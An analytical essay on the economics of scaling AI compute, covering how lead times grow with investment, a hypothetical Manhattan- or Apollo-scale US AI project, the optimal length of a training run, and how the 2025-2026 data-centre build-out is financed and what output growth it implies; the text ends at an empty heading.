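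This approach becomes slower as projects get larger. Epoch AI estimates how the lead time, which is the time between planning a new model and putting it to use, grows with a developer's investment in computing.

| Investment in computing | What takes the time | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
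| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the lead time. In mid-2025 OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of computing, and the amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

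A simple calculation gives nearly the same delay. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little over five 2.2-fold steps. If each step took a year, the cluster would be ready by late 2030. But if a tenfold increase adds a year to the length of a step, a 2.2-fold increase, which is about a third of a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale, adds about four months. Each step therefore takes about four months longer than the one before, and together they take 9.3 years, which moves the date to late 2034. If a tenfold increase added only four months, which Epoch AI considers possible, the date would be 2032.

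The argument assumes that investors wait for the results of one step before paying for the next, but they may not have to. A company can start building its next data centre while the last one is under construction, and earlier AI products already provide some evidence about demand. Lead times can also shrink. Projects the size of xAI's Colossus data centre usually take one to two years, but xAI built it in 122 days. OpenAI's computing budget roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, so its spending hasn't started to slow yet. Epoch AI expected that even if spending slowed, developers could keep scaling up their training runs for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips.

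### From the best budget to a likely one

The planner spends $10 trillion on chips, while real investors spent $200 billion in 2024. The adjustment-cost formula gives a rough idea of how much less investors would have to value chips to explain this gap. An extra dollar's worth of chips, at list price, costs (2x + 1)^3 dollars. With the default starting values, that cost is 19 times higher at the planner's level of spending than at the investors'. Investors would therefore choose the smaller budget if an extra chip were worth about one-nineteenth as much to them as to the planner.

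An investor who expected to keep a fifth of the gains, and who thought scaling had a one in four chance of working, would value a chip at a twentieth of what it is worth to the planner. The calculation is rough because the value of an extra chip also depends on how many others there are. But it suggests that ordinary doubts and competition can produce a fiftyfold difference in spending, even if investors don't dismiss AI or irrationally fear investing in it.

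The planner's budget is therefore a poor forecast of actual spending, but it does show that the 1% of American GDP in Cotra's model isn't an economic limit. If AI were certain to do all human work, paying far more would be worthwhile. Changes in investors' expectations could also greatly affect spending well before the economy grows. By the same formula, investors who came to believe chips were worth twice as much would spend about 2.5 times as much on them.

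## A state project on the scale of Apollo, and the choice to wait

The planner in GATE would spend about a quarter of world output on AI. No government has spent anything like that on one technology, though governments have paid for very large projects. In July 2025 Arden Berg and Anson Ho of Epoch AI calculated what the United States could buy if it spent as large a share of GDP on AI as it once spent on the atomic bomb or the space programme. In their scenario the government also takes over most of the AI chips that private companies own. They weren't predicting this, but a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI in November 2024.

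### What the precedents cost

The Manhattan Project lasted five fiscal years, from 1942 to 1946, and its annual cost peaked at 0.4% of GDP, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The same share of today's GDP would be about $122 billion a year. Apollo lasted 14 fiscal years and also peaked at 0.4%. Berg and Ho's higher figure of 0.8%, or $244 billion a year, is for all of NASA. It may be slightly too high, because in the Congressional Research Service's figures Apollo accounted for $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in 1966, which implies about 0.6% for the whole agency.

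Casey Dreier, who compiled the costs for The Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, puts the whole lunar effort at $28 billion, or $326 billion in 2024 prices. Spending the same share of the economy in 2020 would have required $717 billion, more than twice as much, because the economy has grown since the 1960s.

The $717 billion comes to about 3.4% of one year's GDP, spread over more than a decade. Berg and Ho assume 0.8% a year for three years, or 2.4% in total, which is about 70% of the lunar effort's share in much less time. Funding for both earlier programmes fell quickly after the peak, so they are weak evidence that a government would keep up such spending for long.

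### From dollars to a training run

Berg and Ho set aside a fifth of the money for costs other than hardware. They assume that a dollar buys chips with a peak speed of 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second in the first year, and 30% more in each later year:

combined peak speed = 0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10^10 = 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP per second

The chips then train one model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of peak speed. Using less precise numbers in the arithmetic doubles the speed:

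training run = 1.7 × 10^22 × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 = 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

Spending at the Manhattan Project's peak share would halve this.

As a check, Berg and Ho also estimated how many chips the country would have anyway. American companies owned about $99 billion worth of AI hardware and were on course to buy about $230 billion more each year, which would give them the equivalent of 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2027. They estimated that all these chips would perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. The speed and utilisation used in their first calculation would give 1.8 × 10^29, close to their headline figure of 2 × 10^29.

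The chips would need an estimated 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 gigawatts. The United States already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the Defense Production Act lets the government require suppliers to fill its orders first. New plants for 7.4 gigawatts would cost only about $8 billion.

The power estimate of 7.4 gigawatts is probably too low. A server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts. Scaling that up to 27 million chips, adding 10% for cooling and other overheads, and allowing for two years of 40% annual efficiency gains gives about 19 gigawatts. Getting close to 7.4 requires multiplying by 0.4 again, for the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. But a chip waiting for data still draws much of its rated power, so 15 gigawatts seems more likely, well above the planned gas capacity. Twice as many power plants would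 still be a small part of the budget, but plants this large usually take about five years to build. Splitting the run between several sites would make the problem easier.

### A gain that comes once

When Berg and Ho wrote, the largest training run was xAI's Grok 3, at about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Their project's run would be 500 times larger. If training computation grew fourfold a year from Grok 3's release in February 2025, an ordinary developer would reach that size in August 2029, twenty months after the project would. Berg and Ho round this gain to two years.

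Very little of this gain comes from extra money, because companies were already on course to spend almost as much. Most of it comes from putting the companies' chips under one organisation, which Berg and Ho estimate would multiply the computation available to the largest project by four or five, a gain of about a year. The rest comes from giving a single run a larger share of the chips than any company would, since companies also need them for experiments and customers.

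A country can pool its chips only once. After that, the computation available to a project with a fixed share of GDP grows only as fast as chips improve and the economy expands, about 1.34-fold a year if FLOP per dollar rises 30% and output 3%. The table shows how much sooner a one-time increase in the largest run would bring any later milestone, depending on how fast computation would otherwise have grown.

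| One-time increase | Growth of 4-fold a year | 2-fold a year | 1.34-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (from the Manhattan Project's share to NASA's) | 6 months | 1 year | 2.4 years |
| 4.5-fold (pooling the companies' chips) | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 5.1 years |
| 10-fold | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 7.9 years |

A national effort would therefore save the most time if growth in computation had already slowed. The calculation leaves out the feedback loop in Davidson's model.

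Berg and Ho accept several objections. A war over Taiwan might prompt such a project, but it could also cut off Nvidia's supply of chips. Heavy demand could raise prices, and a doubling would halve the size of the run and cut the project's gain by six months.

Their most serious objection is that developers learn how to train a very large model by first training smaller ones, and more money doesn't let them take these steps all at once. A 500-fold increase is 2.7 tenfold steps. If each step took eighteen months of tests and training, a project starting in July 2025 would take about four years and finish in mid-2029, at almost the same time as an ordinary developer.

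### Why a later run can overtake an earlier one

A government could also wait, because the same training run gets cheaper every year. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, asked when a developer with a fixed budget should buy chips and start a run that has to end by a deadline. Starting early leaves more time for training, while starting late means better chips and better algorithms. Let H be the computation that the budget would deliver in a year with today's chips, g the rate of improvement, S the starting date and T the deadline, both in years from now:

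effective computation by the deadline = H × e^(g × S) × (T − S)

This is largest when the run lasts 1/g years. In 2025, Epoch AI updated the inputs to a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms and a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in hardware. These multiply to 4.05-fold a year, so g is ln(4.05), or 1.40, and the best run length is 8.6 months. The table uses these rates and a deadline three years away. One unit is what the budget would deliver in a year if the run started now.

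| Start | Length of run | Effective computation |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 36 months | 3.0 |
| After 12 months | 24 months | 8.1 |
| After 24 months | 12 months | 16.4 |
| After 27.4 months | 8.6 months | 17.5 |
| After 33 months | 3 months | 11.7 |

If one developer starts training now and another starts twelve months later with the same budget, the second catches up after only four months of training, so the first is ahead for sixteen months.

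The limit on the length of a training run depends on what improves. With the slower rates of 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found a limit of 3.6 years if only hardware improves, 1.2 years if algorithms improve too, and 6.5 months if budgets also grow. A developer who can add chips during a run has no reason to wait for a bigger budget, which raises the 6.5-month limit to 10.2 months. Better algorithms are still a reason to wait, because developers largely fix the training method at the start. If only the budget grew, by 3% a year, the same formula would give a limit of 34 years for a developer who couldn't add chips during the run.

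Sevilla and colleagues considered the objection that developers don't work to a fixed deadline. They replied that many developers start at different times, and whoever comes closest to the best training length will have the largest model. The formula also holds for a developer who only wants to finish a given task as soon as possible. Suppose a run would take ten years with today's chips and algorithms. Waiting 23 months and then training for 8.6 months would finish it in about two years and seven months. So while technology improves this fast, a civilisation can't make an unaffordable run affordable by spreading it over decades. Its budget for a run is roughly what it can spend at one time.

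The theory is weaker as a description of what developers do. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* found that past runs were short enough to fit every limit except the shortest, but that the data didn't support the theory of how developers choose how long to train. A reply to it argued that developers mainly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, though its author still expected a limit of about a year to hold.

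Training times had been growing 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expected them to reach the limit around 2027. Longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in computation since 2018, so once training times stop growing, developers will need to add chips faster to keep computation growing at the same pace.

### When it pays to start early

At the 2025 rates, a run that costs $244 billion today would cost $60 billion in a year and $15 billion in two years. Starting now instead of next year costs an extra $184 billion, and starting next year instead of the year after costs an extra $45 billion. A government that valued having the model a year sooner at $100 billion should wait one year and then start the run. This assumes other people keep improving chips and algorithms. If everyone waited, or if a state project took over the chips that researchers use for experiments, costs would fall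 more slowly.

Finishing a year earlier can be worth much more to a country with a rival. If two countries have the same technology and each waits for the best moment, the one with four times the budget finishes one year earlier, whatever the size of the task, while the other spends a quarter as much. Paying for the lead makes sense only if a country could use that year to do something valuable, such as gain a lasting military advantage, or if it fears that its rival would. If both countries quadruple their budgets, both finish a year sooner, so neither gains a lead.

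The United States spent early on the Manhattan Project for fear of a rival. Nobody knew whether uranium or plutonium would be easier to produce, and the government built plants for both because Germany might have been working on a bomb. The final cost was $2.2 billion, about fifteen times the original estimate. The American Moon programmes allow a comparison between a hurried effort, Apollo, and a slower one, Artemis. The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* puts Apollo's cost up to the first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars. Artemis, the current programme, should cost about $105 billion from 2017 to its first landing, planned for 2028. Apollo took eight years from President Kennedy's decision to the first landing, and Artemis will take at least eleven. Part of the saving probably comes from what engineers learned from Apollo rather than from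 the slower pace.

Early spending can also make sense if a country expects to lose its supply of chips, as the United States might in a war over Taiwan. Without that risk, there is a good case for buying chips late, because they lose their value quickly. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, so a government that expects a race could build them first. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a paper from the research institute RAND that also favours spending now to keep options open. Its proposals include tools for monitoring who has computing power and for verifying international agreements, which a country would want in place before a crisis.

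### State projects since mid-2025

In November 2025 the White House order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order tells the Department of Energy to build a shared platform of computers, data and AI models for scientific research, to the extent that Congress funds it. The project's budget is far smaller than the Manhattan Project's.

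The Genesis Mission had no defined budget at first. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money will come from existing agencies such as NASA, and that total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. Even if the agencies spent it all in one year, it would be about 0.016% of GDP, one twenty-fifth of the Manhattan Project's peak share. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, denies diverting other research funds to it, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

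The government hasn't pooled the companies' chips either. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) describes funding for 278 separate projects, the largest of which receives $60 million over three years for work on nuclear energy. Companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Google have pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*), but they keep the hardware.

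China's plans are much larger. In June 2026, *China plans $295B AI data center buildout* (Virata, 2026) reported that the government was preparing a state-backed investment of about 2 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes it as a national computing grid that would run mostly on Chinese chips. The next month, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026), an official at China's economic planning agency forecast 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030. This broader figure probably includes the earlier plan.

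That is about $118 billion a year, or roughly 0.6% of China's GDP, which is between the Manhattan Project's peak share and the figure Berg and Ho use for NASA. But the official expects most of the money to come from companies, and it will pay for computing of all kinds across the country. China would be spending a similar share of its GDP to those earlier efforts without concentrating its chips on one training run, and most of the gain in Berg and Ho's estimate comes from that concentration.

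## The build-out of 2025 and 2026 and the growth it presupposes

American technology companies now spend a far larger share of GDP on computing than the US government spent on the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Most of the money comes from Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the five companies' worldwide capital expenditure.

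| Year | Capital expenditure | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The 2026 total relies mostly on the companies' own forecasts. No company had published a forecast for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's total from signed contracts, leases that haven't started and production plans. The totals include warehouses and offices, which have little to do with AI. They leave out xAI and four smaller data-centre companies, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025.

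Forecasts for 2026 rose during the year. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the figure at nearly $700 billion, and by September Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) forecast more than $800 billion. Wachter and Wachter's figure of $755 billion is probably lower partly because they count Microsoft and Oracle by fiscal years that end in June and May, before the latest and largest quarters.

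Earlier studies expected much less. In the most aggressive scenario of *The AI Power Surge*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, spending on generative AI totals $2.35 trillion by 2030. The five companies' spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2.45 trillion, though not all of it is for generative AI.

### Why the published shares differ

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a much lower figure, 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. It counts only investment located in the United States, and includes data-centre construction, networking equipment, and company spending on computers above the 2015–2022 trend.

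The two measures agree once they cover the same place and time. Stewart reports that the large technology companies spent $156 billion in the first quarter, a yearly rate of $624 billion, or 2.0% of GDP. About 70% of such spending is in the United States, so the domestic part is 1.4% of GDP. The match is partly coincidence, since the company totals include warehouses and Epoch AI's total includes other companies. The rest of the difference is due to timing, since the five companies have to average $200 billion in each of the remaining quarters to reach $755 billion for the year.

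Van Nieuwerburgh's figure is higher still, an average of 3.6% of GDP from 2025 to 2032, because it is a projection of everything developers plan to build. A data centre that draws one gigawatt costs about $41 billion, including $28 billion for chips and other computing equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to complete 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, which would cost $7.5 trillion. Work on data centres that open after 2032 brings the total to $10.3 trillion. In the March draft of the same paper, Van Nieuwerburgh projected a total of $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of GDP, so the dollar estimate rose by a quarter in six months.

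Ordinary economic growth hardly affects these shares. Wachter and Wachter assume that nominal GDP grows by 3% a year. If it grew by 5%, the share for 2027 would be 3.2% instead of 3.4%.

### Railways, highways and data centres

Van Nieuwerburgh compares the projected spending with earlier American building booms.

| Build-out | Period | Average share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
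| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecommunications and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI data centres (projected) | 2025–2032 | 3.6% |

The AI build-out would be the largest of the five, but most of it hasn't happened yet. The 1.4% that Epoch AI measured for early 2026 is higher than the averages for electrification and telecommunications but lower than those for highways and railways. Spending has to keep rising to reach Van Nieuwerburgh's average. If the five companies' spending up to 2027 is roughly what the whole country invests, $8.1 trillion remains for the following five years. That is $1.6 trillion a year, or about 4% of GDP if nominal GDP grows by 5% a year.

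Rails and roads last for decades, but Wachter and Wachter assume that AI chips and servers last four years. An AI company that stopped buying them would soon have much less computing capacity. At $28 billion of equipment per gigawatt, replacing a quarter of the equipment in 183 gigawatts of data centres every year would cost about $1.3 trillion a year, if prices per gigawatt stayed the same.

The boom is also mostly American. Apricitas, an economics newsletter, notes that investment in computers is still below its 2022 peak in Canada and the United Kingdom and is not accelerating rapidly in Europe or Japan. Worldwide AI investment is modest compared with world output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts it at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1%.

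### How little of it goes to one training run

These totals cover more than the cost of training a single model. Training GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million, or 6% of the $7 billion that OpenAI spent on computing in 2024. OpenAI's computing bill rose to about $16 billion in 2025, and the $50 billion it plans to spend in 2026 would pay for 125 training runs as expensive as GPT-4.5's.

Some recent models have cost even less. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026; also reported in Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). At the H800 rental price calculated earlier, 10^26 FLOP costs about $220 million. Grok 3 used four times that much computation in early 2025. If the largest training runs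 kept growing fourfold a year, those of August 2026 would have used about thirty times 10^26 FLOP.

On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's count of training computation includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks, so the low figure doesn't come from leaving that stage out. A reply noted that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its largest ones may well have used more. Anthropic's statement shows that a company can release models at or near the frontier without a record-sized training run, though the biggest runs may still be growing. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms and not just from more computation, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

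Anthropic spent a total of $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, 55% of its revenue, according to its filing to sell shares to the public (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts third-quarter compute spending at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about 0.5% of a year's spending at the third-quarter rate.

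That total includes training, experiments and the cost of serving customers, so it is only an upper limit on what any one model cost to develop. Even if all of Anthropic's first-half computing spending had gone to a single model, that model would have cost about 0.03% of a year's US GDP.

Developers could train much larger models with the chips they already have. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Running all of it for 100 days at 40% of peak speed would deliver about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take less than two days. OpenAI has good reason not to use all its chips this way, because it would have to stop serving customers and running experiments.

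Cotra's model allowed 1% of GDP a year for one whole AI project. The five companies' combined spending passed that level in 2025, but training GPT-4.5 cost only about 0.001% of GDP. So total spending on AI has grown faster than Cotra expected, while the cost of a training run has not risen to match. Treating the whole build-out as a budget for training one model would make an enormous run seem much closer than it is.

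### From dollars to working chips

Chips must be installed in a building with power before they can be used. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were in operation. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install chips in early 2025 and a few weeks by the end of the year.

Spending also raises prices when supply can't keep up. Epoch AI reports that the hourly rent for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, so a fixed budget bought 23% less computing. For renters, the increase cancelled roughly a year of technical progress, because chips normally become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Stewart describes an estimate that the world's supply of tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. As long as that continues, part of every additional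 dollar goes to existing chip owners.

Axios notes that some of the technology companies' spending secures power contracts and leases on data centres that will open later. Capital expenditure is therefore a poor measure of the computing available in the same year.

Either processors or memory can limit capacity, and buying more processors doesn't help much when memory is short. Li and Bye therefore based their count of AI agents on shipments of memory chips.

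Electricity supply takes longer to expand than chip purchases. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt data centre uses as much electricity as 170,000 average American households. At that rate, 183 gigawatts would match the consumption of about 156 million households, more than the country has. In June 2026 the federal energy regulator approved a reform meant to cut the wait for a grid connection from several years to about 90 days. AEI, another Washington think tank, notes that the regulator still can't speed up permits for transmission lines or choose sites for new power stations, so a data centre may get its connection approved quickly and still have to wait for electricity.

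### Borrowing against future revenue

Until recently the large technology companies could pay for their data centres out of their profits. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that in 2026 their capital expenditure will exceed their combined operating cash flow (the cash their businesses bring in) for the first time. They are making up the difference with loans, leases and joint ventures.

The March draft cites an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley that the companies' additional computing will cost $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028 and that outside investors will supply more than half. About $800 billion would come from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, $200 billion from corporate bonds and $150 billion from securities backed by particular assets. Debt would make up about 40% of the whole investment. The share is closer to 70 to 80% for buildings and power equipment alone, because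 the technology companies tend to pay for the chips themselves and let lenders finance the rest.

Meta's Hyperion data centre will provide about two gigawatts for around $30 billion, and Meta has sold an 80% stake in it. That is $15 billion per gigawatt, close to the $13 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh allows for buildings and power, so the price probably excludes most of the chips.

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and couldn't borrow on this scale alone. They sign contracts with the cloud companies, whose good credit persuades lenders to finance the data centres. So lenders depend on the cloud companies, which partly depend on a few AI developers whose revenue has to keep growing. Chips are also weak collateral, because a four-year-old AI chip may be worth very little, whereas a lender can repossess a ten-year-old aircraft and lease it to another airline.

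Moving data centres into separately financed companies also makes the debt harder to see. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that borrowing against the data centres can rise while the technology companies' own reported debt stays low, which can make the risks "more layered, correlated, and difficult to observe".

Anthropic's spending commitments show how much future revenue one developer is counting on. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts them at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, up from the $630 billion that Tully counted in October. About half, $451.6 billion, falls due by the end of 2030, an average of roughly $106 billion a year, compared with about $40 billion a year at the current rate. Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on computing. At that share, spending $106 billion a year would require yearly revenue of about $183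 billion, a little over twice October's $81 billion run rate.

This is a large bet, but Anthropic isn't close to running out of money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, and that its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive. In November Anthropic proposed selling 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The sale would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, enough to pay for about a year and a half of computing at the third-quarter rate.

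### Working backwards from investment to growth

Wachter and Wachter calculate how much output would be needed to justify the investment in AI, whereas the estimates in earlier sections used forecasts of output to work out how much AI the economy could pay for. They assume that companies don't knowingly invest at a loss, so the amount companies spend reveals how productive they expect AI to be.

Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each sector produces according to the same formula:

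output = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

K is the sector's capital, such as chips and buildings, and z is its productivity. A company keeps adding capital until the next dollar's worth earns just enough to cover the return investors demand and the cost of wear. For AI, Wachter and Wachter set these at 15% and 25% a year:

(1/3) × (z ÷ K)^(2/3) = 0.15 + 0.25

The left side is what an extra dollar of capital earns in a year. Since the right side is fixed, z and K have to rise in the same proportion. If companies want 2.7 times as much capital, they must think the sector has become 2.7 times as productive.

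The remaining step is to work out how much capital they want. In 2022 the five companies invested $155 billion. If that only replaced the 25% that wore out, they had $620 billion of capital. Let J be the size of the jump in productivity. The companies first replace a quarter of the old capital and expand the stock J-fold, then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

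investment from 2024 to 2027 = $620 billion × (0.25 + (J − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × J)

Setting the left side to $2,452 billion gives J = 2.69.

In the model, the AI sector made up 3.1% of output before the boom. To justify the investment through 2027, it would need to become 2.69 times as large, which adds 3.1% × 1.69, or about 5% of output.

The paper's higher figures come from Wachter and Wachter's further assumption that 2029 and 2030 each have a 50% chance of another jump of the same size. They chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty and did not derive it from the investment data.

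| Further jumps | Assumed probability | Extra output by 2030 | AI sector's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

If no further jump comes, investment falls by about 60% from its 2027 level, because companies have all the capital they want and only replace what wears out. Investment stays above $1 trillion a year only if there is at least one more jump. Wachter and Wachter place Van Nieuwerburgh's projected build-out between the cases with one and two further jumps, so lenders who finance it are implicitly betting on growth far above 5%.

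Wachter and Wachter also estimate how often jumps will occur after 2030. In May 2026 the companies in the S&P 500 share index paid dividends of 1.06% of their share price. If investors demand a return of 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. Jumps of 2.69-fold would produce that growth if they had a 4% chance of happening each year. This is the weakest part of the paper. The 4% is uncertain because the calculation applies the expected growth of the whole stock market to the AI sector and leaves out the money companies return to shareholders by buying back shares.

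### How solid the 5% is

Some assumptions affect the size of the productivity jump much more than they affect the growth figure. If half of the $155 billion spent in 2022 had nothing to do with AI and continued unchanged, the AI sector would have started half as large, and its productivity would have had to rise 4.4-fold instead of 2.7-fold. The extra output would be the same, because the larger jump would apply to a smaller sector.

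Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that later spending implies a bigger jump in productivity. Their formula assumes that companies expand at once, but three-quarters of the spending falls in 2026 and 2027, which leaves less time for the equipment to wear out. Adding each year's spending to the stock and removing a quarter for wear gives about $2.16 trillion of capital at the end of 2027, 3.5 times the starting amount. A 3.5-fold jump in productivity would add nearly 8% to output.

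On the other hand, Wachter and Wachter's estimate could be too high, because it assumes that capital receives one-third of income, the standard figure for the whole economy. Data centres employ few people, so capital may receive a much larger share of what the AI sector earns. If that share were two-thirds, the same investment would pay for itself with half as much additional output.

Wachter and Wachter compare the gain with the American economy, although the five companies build and sell worldwide. The extra output in their basic case is about $1.26 trillion a year, which is 5% of the American economy in their model but about 1% of world output. If much of the benefit goes to customers abroad, the build-out could pay for itself without an American boom.

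### Whether the investment can pay off

At the end of 2027, the companies would have about $1.54 trillion more capital than before the boom. At the model's rate of 40% a year to cover returns and depreciation, this extra capital would have to earn roughly $620 billion a year before depreciation.

Current revenue is much lower but growing quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in a year, from $13 billion to over $40 billion in August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $81 billion in October. Together the two companies bring in over $120 billion a year at these rates, which also has to cover staff and other costs. The comparison is rough because the five companies also earn money from AI in other ways, such as better-targeted advertising. But AI revenue probably has to grow several-fold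 within a few years for the investment to earn the return its owners want.

Growth at the past year's pace would easily achieve that, but that pace may not last. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter and grew by 45% in the third.

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu made a much lower estimate of AI's effect. He added up the tasks that AI could take over and the savings on each, and concluded, according to Wachter and Wachter, that AI would raise productivity by a total of about 0.7% over ten years. In a $30.5 trillion economy, that is about $210 billion a year. Even if data-centre owners captured all of it, they would earn only about a third of the $620 billion.

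The two estimates can't both be right unless the companies are making a serious mistake or earning much of their money from abroad or at someone else's expense. An estimate built from tasks depends on which tasks AI can do, and AI can do far more in 2026 than in 2024, which is a reason to expect Acemoglu's figure to be too low. This doesn't confirm the 5%, because the companies' investment is evidence only of what they believe.

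Companies can also gain without raising output much. If an AI service charges $49 for work that used to cost $50, its owner collects $49 but the customer saves only $1. The economy gains more than that only if the person who used to do the work finds other productive work. An advertising company that uses AI to win customers from a rival may also earn a good return while adding little to total output. Wachter and Wachter's model leaves out such gains because its AI revenue comes from additional production.

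Companies racing each other can invest too much even if each is right about the technology, because several may build for the same customers, each expecting to win most of them. Wachter and Wachter test an extreme version, in which every company plans as if it will be the only survivor. The investment then implies a productivity jump of 2.0-fold at Amazon, 2.5 at Meta, 3.1 at Alphabet, 3.6 at Microsoft and 6.1 at Oracle. So even a company that expects to beat all its competitors still needs a large jump. If some companies fail, the economy gets less from the investment than the companies jointly expected.

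The other possibility is that managers are too optimistic, as telecommunications companies were in the late 1990s when they laid far more optical fibre than customers needed. Wachter and Wachter accept that their estimate would then be wrong, and that the build-out would be the largest misallocation of capital in history. They add that managers may instead invest too little, because they are cautious or don't want to change a business that works.

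A technology can succeed even if companies overbuild it. American railways grew from 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, and companies later abandoned about 63% of it. Yet output per person rose 2.8-fold between 1850 and 1910, and most of the abandonment came decades later, when cars and trucks took over the traffic. The comparison is less reassuring for buyers of AI chips. Railway owners who had too few passengers at first could wait for the population to grow, but if equipment bought in 2026 loses 25% of its value each year, about two-thirds of that value will be gone by 2030.

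### Construction is not yet productivity

Building data centres raises GDP during construction, whether or not anyone uses them profitably afterwards. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in US output over the year to the end of 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh, in a March draft, attributes essentially all growth in the last quarter of that year to AI infrastructure. His estimate apparently covers only that quarter, when growth from other sources may have been weak. Neither estimate measures what AI adds to output once the data centres are running.

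The official figures also leave out some of the income from the boom. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has them made abroad, and Epoch AI estimates that the statistics omit most of its earnings from these chips, lowering measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points.

A productivity boom could be coming even if it doesn't show in the data yet. According to Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a technology with many uses usually becomes better and cheaper first, then companies adopt it and invest, and productivity rises measurably across the economy only after that. Electricity took about 40 years to spread from power companies to factories and services. If AI took that long, most of the chips bought in 2026 would wear out before the main gains arrived, so the investment presupposes that AI spreads much faster.

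### Spending after 2027

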